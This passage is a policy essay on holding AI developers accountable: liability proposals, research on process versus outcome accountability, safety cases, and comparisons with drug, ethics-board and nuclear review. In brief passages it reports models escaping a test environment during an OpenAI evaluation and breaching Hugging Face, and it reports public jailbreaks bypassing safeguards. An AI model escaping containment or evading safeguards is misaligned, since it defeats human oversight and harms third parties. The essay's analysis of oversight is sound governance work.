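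That reply assumes executives estimate the risk correctly. If they estimate a 1 in 1,000 risk as 1 in 20,000, they will expect to pay only a twentieth of what they should. They might also care more about beating a rival this year than about a lawsuit that may never come. Liability therefore seems better suited to moderate harms, which companies have some experience with and can pay for, than to the catastrophes that most worry its supporters.

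### Proposals since the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 turned liability for AI into a practical question. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argued that advanced AI fits an existing category in American law, ultrahazardous activity, because it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states would let victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models recover damages without proving negligence or a defect.

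Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or was plainly less safe than people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This treats the result as evidence of carelessness, which is reasonable when the developer holds nearly all the other evidence. A careful developer might want good records for its defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers, though companies may fear that candid records will help the other side in court.

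According to VentureBeat (2025), the RISE Act that Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 would shield AI developers from liability if they were open about how they trained their models and what the models were designed to do. This openness would help outsiders judge the process, but the shield would leave some victims to bear losses they did nothing to cause.

More recent proposals in Congress would extend liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The European Union, by contrast, withdrew its proposed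 AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On that description, liability depends on what the model did, regardless of how careful the developer was, which is close to strict liability. Government evaluators would also work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

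The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, says the act would also impose civil penalties for violations. These could apply to a careless company even if its carelessness had caused no harm. The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published the outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. As of 4 December the act was still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

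### What the Hugging Face breach can settle

Results are needed to work out what a company owes. OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face nothing without the breach, and the size of any debt now depends on the damage. Porcaro describes the data compromised in the reported breaches as fairly benign, mainly answers to a test of hacking ability, so compensation alone would probably be small compared with the harm the same access could have caused.

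The breach also gave outsiders good reason to doubt OpenAI's controls, and it led to reporting, which Porcaro cites, that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. That delay is more specific evidence about the company's monitoring than the breach itself. The more investigators learn about what OpenAI's staff did, the less the breach adds to their judgment of the company.

Blame depends on what the staff knew and could have done. By one account, they saw in late May that models were escaping the test environment and let the evaluation continue. Whether that was reasonable depends on what they understood at the time, what would have been lost by stopping, and who had the authority to stop it. Their decision would be just as reasonable or unreasonable if the models had never reached Hugging Face.

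## What happens when people must answer for their process

A company that expects outsiders to judge how it makes decisions may decide more carefully, or it may only produce better paperwork. Premise 5, that judging the process does more good than harm, depends on which happens. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, which means having to justify how you made a decision, from outcome accountability, which means answering only for the result. Most workplaces mix the two, but experimenters have separated them to see which improves judgment more.

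### Experiments on explaining a decision

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Some participants expected an interview about how they made their judgments, while others could earn a bonus for good answers. In one experiment, process accountability improved calibration, so the things people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In another, it made people better at telling true from false. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that overall accuracy did not improve in either experiment. People who had to explain themselves also used irrelevant information more often.

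Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without any advice. Consistent with this view, Simonson and Staw found that people who had to justify their process were less likely to keep funding a failing project just because they had already spent money on it. However, Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment* that a later attempt to replicate the effect failed. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020), an eye-tracking study, found that a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes.

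In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded from a review of the research that accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and people who learn that they must explain themselves only after they have made a decision tend to defend it. An AI company meets neither condition if it settles on a release date and then writes its justification for regulators and critics whose opinions it knows well.

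### When explaining does not help

de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found a limit to the benefit. In three studies, participants predicted a quantity from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the clues simply added up, as when each extra room raises a house's price by the same amount. It had no such advantage when the clues interacted, as when a sea view adds far more to the price of a large house than a small one. de Langhe and colleagues think that having to explain a judgment improves step-by-step analysis, but does nothing for the habit of comparing a new case with remembered ones, which works better when clues interact.

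The clues also interact in a release decision. A model's hacking ability is more worrying if the company's monitors are weak, and much more so if thieves could also steal the weights.

Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit even in the simple case. They taught people to use four features, such as leg length and number of spots, to judge how poisonous cartoon bugs were. In one experiment, with 144 people, the features interacted, and in another, with 110, their effects added up. Everyone practised on 25 bugs, judging each one ten times and seeing the right answer each time. One group also had to explain 20 of these 250 judgments, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

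In a final test on a 50-point scale, people who had explained themselves were typically off by 6.2 points in both experiments. People who had explained nothing were typically off by 5.5 points when the features interacted and 5.8 when they added up. These gaps are too small to show that explaining made people less accurate. But the test results in the simpler task were about 11 times as likely if explaining made no difference as if it helped.

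Earlier studies had mostly compared process accountability with outcome accountability, rather than with no accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the difference those studies found may have arisen because outcome accountability makes people's judgments worse, rather than because process accountability makes them better. They also found no clear relation between the quality of people's explanations and the accuracy of their judgments. Judging bugs is very different from judging AI models, but this finding is a reason for caution about rating a lab by how well it writes up its reasoning.

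### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn. A longer test began in August 2014 as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, its 1,850 participants could answer 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All but an untrained comparison group received the same training in good forecasting practice. Researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or an equal mix of both.

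Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained raters, who read each forecaster's written reasons without seeing the probability. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

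| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often a written comment led its reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew during the season. The difference was smaller for individual forecasters, and it disappeared on one of the two measures. The guidelines do not seem to have caused the process group's lower accuracy, because in every group the people who reported using them more were also more accurate. Perhaps forecasters who answered only for their process had too little reason to look for anything better than the guidelines.

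The process group was the least accurate but wrote the most persuasive comments, so ranking the groups by how convincing their reasons were would have put it first. Its comments were still useful, because when readers changed their forecasts, they moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, whichever group had written the comment.

The tournament suited outcome accountability, because forecasters received clear results about three times a month and could learn from them. Process accountability is more likely to help where good procedures are already known, where results come too late or depend too much on luck for people to learn from them, or where people need to pass on what they know. Decisions about whether to release a powerful model are often both highly random and politically charged, and neither kind of accountability reliably helps with such tasks. *Accounting For The Situational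 Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgment on tasks with either feature, and sometimes made it worse.

The tournament is a good argument for holding labs accountable for results on jailbreaks and wrong answers, which they can count every week. It offers little guidance on rare disasters, because labs get no regular feedback about those. The main reason to hold labs accountable for their process in such cases is the lack of an alternative.

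### How a judged process becomes a performance

The laboratory results may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that participants usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so the safest course was to think hard. Employees usually do know, so they can satisfy an evaluator by following the approved procedure even when it is a poor one, and if things go wrong they can say they followed best practice.

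People may also choose the kind of reasoning their audience likes. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising managers, calls this "policy bolstering". Research staff who had to justify themselves would probably rely on numbers, as their supervisors do, while creative staff would rely on empathy and personal judgment. A safety team that answers to engineers might likewise favour test scores over a well-founded suspicion that it can't quantify.

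The accounting professor Michael Power made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British institutions in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can rarely check the work itself, such as how well a hospital treats its patients, so they check the hospital's system for controlling the work. The hospital responds by producing records that auditors can check. These records may stop reflecting the work, so that the hospital passes every audit but treats patients no better. Or the audit may change the work itself, as staff put their effort into whatever they can document. In both cases, the audits reassure the public without good reason.

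Judging by results can have the same effect. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that critics blame these agencies for failing to predict events that may be unpredictable, sometimes for missing a threat and sometimes for raising a false alarm. An agency that can't control its results can still show that it has a new procedure, and Tetlock and Mellers think this blame leads to "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform".

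### The Nimrod's safety case

AI companies are starting to use safety cases, a type of document borrowed from older dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For an AI model, the argument may be that it lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A good safety case is close to an ideal record for judging a decision by its process, because it sets out the reasoning so that others can criticize it.

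A bad safety case can be worse than none. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in the *Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger built into the aircraft decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

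BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence accepted the work as finished. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The people supposed to examine its risks had already judged the aircraft by its results, so they treated the examination as paperwork.

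Haddon-Cave knew about the fire, which may have made the danger look more obvious than it was. But anyone who had checked the file in 2005 could have found the open hazards and unread reports without hindsight.

### Scoring what companies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four categories: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the company. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

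Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. Because the scores depend on the text of the framework, a company could in principle reach 54% by rewriting the document without changing anything it does.

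One criterion is whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes such a role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was 0%. These scores measure only the written policy, so a company could score 100% without following its policy or reasoning soundly about releases. To check whether the company follows its policy, an assessor would have to find out whether the executive sees the evidence in time and has ever delayed a release. Checking the executive's reasoning would mean reading the argument for a particular release and looking for mistakes.

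Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have committed to in writing, and that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. Their work is still useful because nobody can check whether a company kept a promise it never clearly made. They found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development. The law may encourage this vagueness, since California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little.

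Reading a framework's reasoning leads to different complaints than scoring it against a checklist. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. In one of them, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because the ability was not yet well enough understood. A checklist might reward Anthropic for admitting the gap. Collman and colleagues object that the two statements don't fit together, since a poorly understood danger may be a large one.

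Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of. These would be rough guesses that outcomes could not confirm for a very long time, but they would make a company's assumptions easier to see. Few frameworks would satisfy Collman and colleagues, who write in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because they believe superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Even so, their point about the contradiction is valid, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

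### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' policies. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include test results, outside testing before release, whistleblower protection and incident handling. For risk assessment, the stated focus is on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator and grades each area from A to F, and the institute averages the grades.

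| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

An expert using judgment can notice a hollow policy that would pass a checklist. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the seven experts disagreed. The experts also depend on public documents and a survey that companies fill in themselves, and only five of the nine companies returned it.

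The institute stopped collecting public evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked Anthropic first overall, with OpenAI narrowly ahead on risk assessment. According to one account, by that date OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after seeing models escape from it, and Anthropic had not yet disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters. Dismissing the grades because of what followed would be outcome bias, and both companies may still be more careful than those ranked below them. But these lapses were failures of process that had already happened, and reviewers could not see them from public evidence.

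The institute concluded that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what the companies did, so stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold.

### Catching an empty procedure

Defenders of judging by process can reply that Power's criticism applies to audits of paperwork. Reviewers can also examine the substance of a company's argument, make spot checks, and compare its claims with data on harms that happen often enough to be counted.

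The forecasting tournament gives some support for reviewing substance. Readers who saw a forecaster's reasons but not the probability usually improved their own forecasts when they acted on those reasons. These readers had training and were working on the same questions, which suggests that reviewers of AI companies need expertise and enough access to form their own view. Outside experts have begun to review the substance of some companies' risk reports.

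With spot checks, unlike published criteria, a company can't prepare only for the items it knows someone will inspect. The evidence that spot checks make people more careful is weak. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked for explanations at random, without warning, accuracy did not improve. But checking a fact is different from asking for an explanation. A single test message would have shown that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, however well the company had documented the filters.

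The best support for using outcome data comes from the forecasters who answered for both accuracy and process. Individually, they were about as accurate as those who answered for accuracy alone, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters who answered for process alone. An AI company could answer for how often its models are jailbroken while also defending its reasoning about rarer dangers. Independent data on model behaviour are becoming available. Whitehead (2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If a company with an impressive framework did badly on such a measure, reviewers would have good reason to examine its procedures more closely.

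A good result would be less informative, since frequent harms may have different causes from rare ones. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms but worse on risk assessment. The comparison is rough because the current harms grade also covers topics such as privacy and military use. Still, it suggests that neither kind of measure can replace the other.

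Premise 5 is therefore much more likely to hold for reviews that test a company's systems and arguments than for those that score its documents. Companies will soon face more review of some kind. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, who could have seen how many hazards were still open just by reading the reports.

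## Review before the event: drug approval, ethics boards, licensing and AI testing

In an ex ante review, someone other than the proposer examines a risky action before it happens. Outcome bias cannot affect the reviewer, because there is no outcome yet. The review also produces a dated record of what people knew and expected, which critics can use later however things turn out.

Governments have long required advance review of new medicines, experiments on people and nuclear reactors. The three systems differ in what an applicant must submit, who decides, what the reviewers record, who can refuse and how much evidence there is that the system works. AI companies face much looser requirements, though Congress is considering bills that would change this.

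### Drug approval

In the United States, a drug company needs the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. To begin testing, it submits animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands. The company then submits its results with an application to sell the drug. For most new drugs, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review.

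Before a phase 3 trial, a drug company and the FDA can agree in writing on the endpoint, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked, such as survival after two years. If patients then do not live longer, the company cannot switch the endpoint to better sleep and claim that the drug worked.

An endpoint can still be a poor measure of the outcome that matters. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors gave them to heart attack survivors hoping to prevent sudden death. In a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Heartbeat readings were a proxy for survival, and the drugs improved the readings but increased deaths. Tests of whether an AI model can break into a practice network are also proxies, and testers have had few chances to check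 them against real harm.

FDA officials make the final decision, but in difficult cases they first ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews, including their disagreements, so outsiders can weigh the objections against the agency's answer without waiting for the result. One of its most disputed decisions concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another of the same design. In November 2020, ten members of an advisory committee said the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was unsure, and none said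 it could. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also objected. Seven months later, the agency approved aducanumab because the drug removed a protein associated with the disease, and three committee members resigned.

### Approving a bad drug and delaying a good one

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. The first mistake is easier to see, because its victims can be identified and have doctors and lawyers, while people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

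Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application for the sedative thalidomide in September 1960. She thought the evidence of safety was weak. After reports of nerve damage in long-term users, she also asked the company to show that the drug did not harm unborn children. The company complained about the delay. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 children worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal the next year. Her questions would have been just as sound if the drug had proved harmless, but people would probably have cited her as an example of red tape.

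Drug regulators notice that approving a harmful drug gets them into more trouble than failing to approve a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find any case where a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Reviewers decide before the outcome is known, but other people judge them afterwards. This gives reviewers a reason to ask for one more study even when the delay will cause more deaths than it prevents.

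The pressure on regulators can change when the people harmed by delay become visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. By 1992 the agency had a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious diseases, and Congress had given it money from industry fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

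How strict a regulator should be depends on the harm done by wrong approvals and by wrong rejections. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, calculates the chance that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, it is 24% to 28%, while for prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is no more than about 1.5%. A single risk limit for every AI model would likewise be too strict for some models and too lenient for others, because the harm from delay differs from model to model.

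Nobody knows exactly how much good drug approval does, because no comparable country sells drugs without it. Trials do catch some bad drugs. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in phase 2 and then failed in phase 3, some because they were unsafe. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, with little gain in quality. Other economists attribute part of the fall to other causes.

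Approval also leaves many safety problems undiscovered. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and found that 71 of them later had a serious new warning, a safety alert or a withdrawal. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

### Research ethics boards

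Research ethics boards review experiments on people, mostly inside universities and hospitals. In 1974, Congress required them for federally funded research, two years after reporters revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men untreated for syphilis for 40 years to study the disease.

A researcher sends an ethics board the consent form and a protocol that explains who will take part, what will happen to them and what the risks are. In the United States, the board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. To approve a study, it must find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It can also demand changes or refuse, and the institution cannot overrule a refusal. The board keeps minutes of its votes and reasons, but the public rarely sees them.

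Ethics boards often reach different decisions on the same protocol. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes a low-risk study that needed approval at 43 hospitals for American veterans. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

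Inconsistent review of a harmless study mainly wastes time. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office tested the review of a dangerous one by inventing a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, along with a company to make it and a doctor to run the trial. It sent the protocol to three private ethics boards. Two rejected it as unsafe, and the third approved it. A company that can choose its own board can keep looking until one approves its study.

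There is hardly any evidence on whether ethics boards reduce harm. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards and found none that measured how well they protect participants. Serious harm is rare in at least some research; Emanuel and colleagues (2015) counted no deaths among 11,028 people in early trials run by the drug company Pfizer. That could be because the boards work or because most researchers are careful anyway, and almost every such trial goes before a board, so there are few unreviewed trials to compare them with. The boards may well prevent the worst abuses, since few researchers would now dare to propose another Tuskegee study.

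### Nuclear licensing

Nobody may build or run a nuclear power plant in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant submits a safety analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents. The commission's staff question it, sometimes for years, and publish their evaluation. An advisory committee of outside experts gives its own view, and opponents can ask for a hearing.

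The commission can refuse an application because the applicant has not made its case, without having to prove that the reactor is dangerous. In January 2022 it rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. It published its reasons and left Oklo free to apply again.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that the commission quantifies a limited set of dangers, those that could damage the reactor's core and release radioactivity. In this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event that could cause an accident and list the sequences of further failures that would damage the core. They estimate the probability of each failure, largely from records of pumps, valves and generators, and multiply the probabilities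 in each sequence. They then add the results to get a yearly risk, which the commission compares with a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and there is a one in ten chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the yearly risk of the core overheating this way is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 2 in a million. Now suppose that one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood. The risk rises to almost 7 in a million, and most of it comes from the shared cause. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

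Probabilistic risk assessment has been better at finding weaknesses in nuclear plants than at estimating their total risk. The first full assessment, in 1975, found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about. Critics said it greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared its estimate of overall risk unreliable. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

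Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than the American goal, though four of the five reactors were outside the commission's authority and three were at Fukushima. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear regulation before the disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone complied with the formal procedures.

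American regulators have hesitated too. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, then let it run until February. Workers later discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The commission had the power to shut the plant down and a specific reason to do so, and only luck prevented an accident.

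### Borrowing nuclear methods without nuclear data

Karnofsky objects to copying these methods for AI because they depend on data that do not exist. When he wrote, in December 2024, there were no case studies of AI-assisted attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and no statistics for estimating how often they would happen. The hacking incidents of 2026 have supplied only a few cases, for one kind of harm. Karnofsky would rather have companies publish rough commitments early and revise them often than wait decades for mature methods. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, but the data are scarce regardless of his interests.

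In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West make almost the opposite complaint, that AI companies borrow terms such as "safety case" from older industries but leave out the agreed limit on risk that made those terms meaningful. They trace such limits to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a yearly risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

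These objections apply to different steps. Deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice that doesn't require failure data, but working out whether a model stays below that limit does require it. A regulator could therefore copy the duty to submit evidence, the published evaluation and the power to refuse, while treating any overall probability as a guess. Even without trusting that probability, it could trace the paths to an accident to find a single failure that would defeat several safeguards at once. The configuration error that left Anthropic's hacking tests open to the internet was such a failure.

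A new drug, like a new AI model, starts with no failure data, so regulators make the company collect it by testing the drug in a few people and then in many. An AI company can also release a model in stages, but a few hundred trusted users might never reveal a rare danger, and a thief could steal the model at any stage.

### Government testing of AI as of December 2026

Government testing of AI before release began as a voluntary arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute examine models that companies agree to share. In November 2024 the two institutes, under earlier names, published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release, which neither institute had the power to delay. The American team found that, in most cases, publicly available jailbreaks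 got past the safeguards it tested.

A blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), reports that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The post calls this a practical checkpoint rather than a legal one.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up another route for review before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model could be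 dangerous in other ways without being covered.

The order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI".

The administration has not published the detailed framework, which it says it finalised on 1 August. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what its legal basis is (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would be exempt. Their developers are the least able to correct a mistake,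 because they cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

Events in June had already cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the reasons included a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. The models returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system de facto licensing, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "arbitrary, post-hoc". Unlike the nuclear commission, the government did not publish a standard in advance or an evaluation afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a good reason to act.

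### What is law and what is a proposal

The executive order directs federal agencies and creates no duty for developers. The laws that bind developers come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

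Some commitments are voluntary rather than set by law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. They also agreed to aim for a review by an independent board committee. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

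A federal power to approve or block AI models has only been proposed. As of 4 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use the government's own evaluators.

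The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which goes beyond reviewing one release at a time. The Commerce Secretary could start issuing emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before most of the act took effect. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

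### How AI review compares

| System | What the applicant submits | Who decides | What the public can read | Who can refuse | Evidence that it prevents harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Trial results, often on agreed endpoints | FDA officials | Staff reviews and committee votes | FDA | Trials catch some bad drugs; the total effect is uncertain |
| Research ethics boards | Protocol and consent form | A local or private board | Usually nothing | The board | Almost none |
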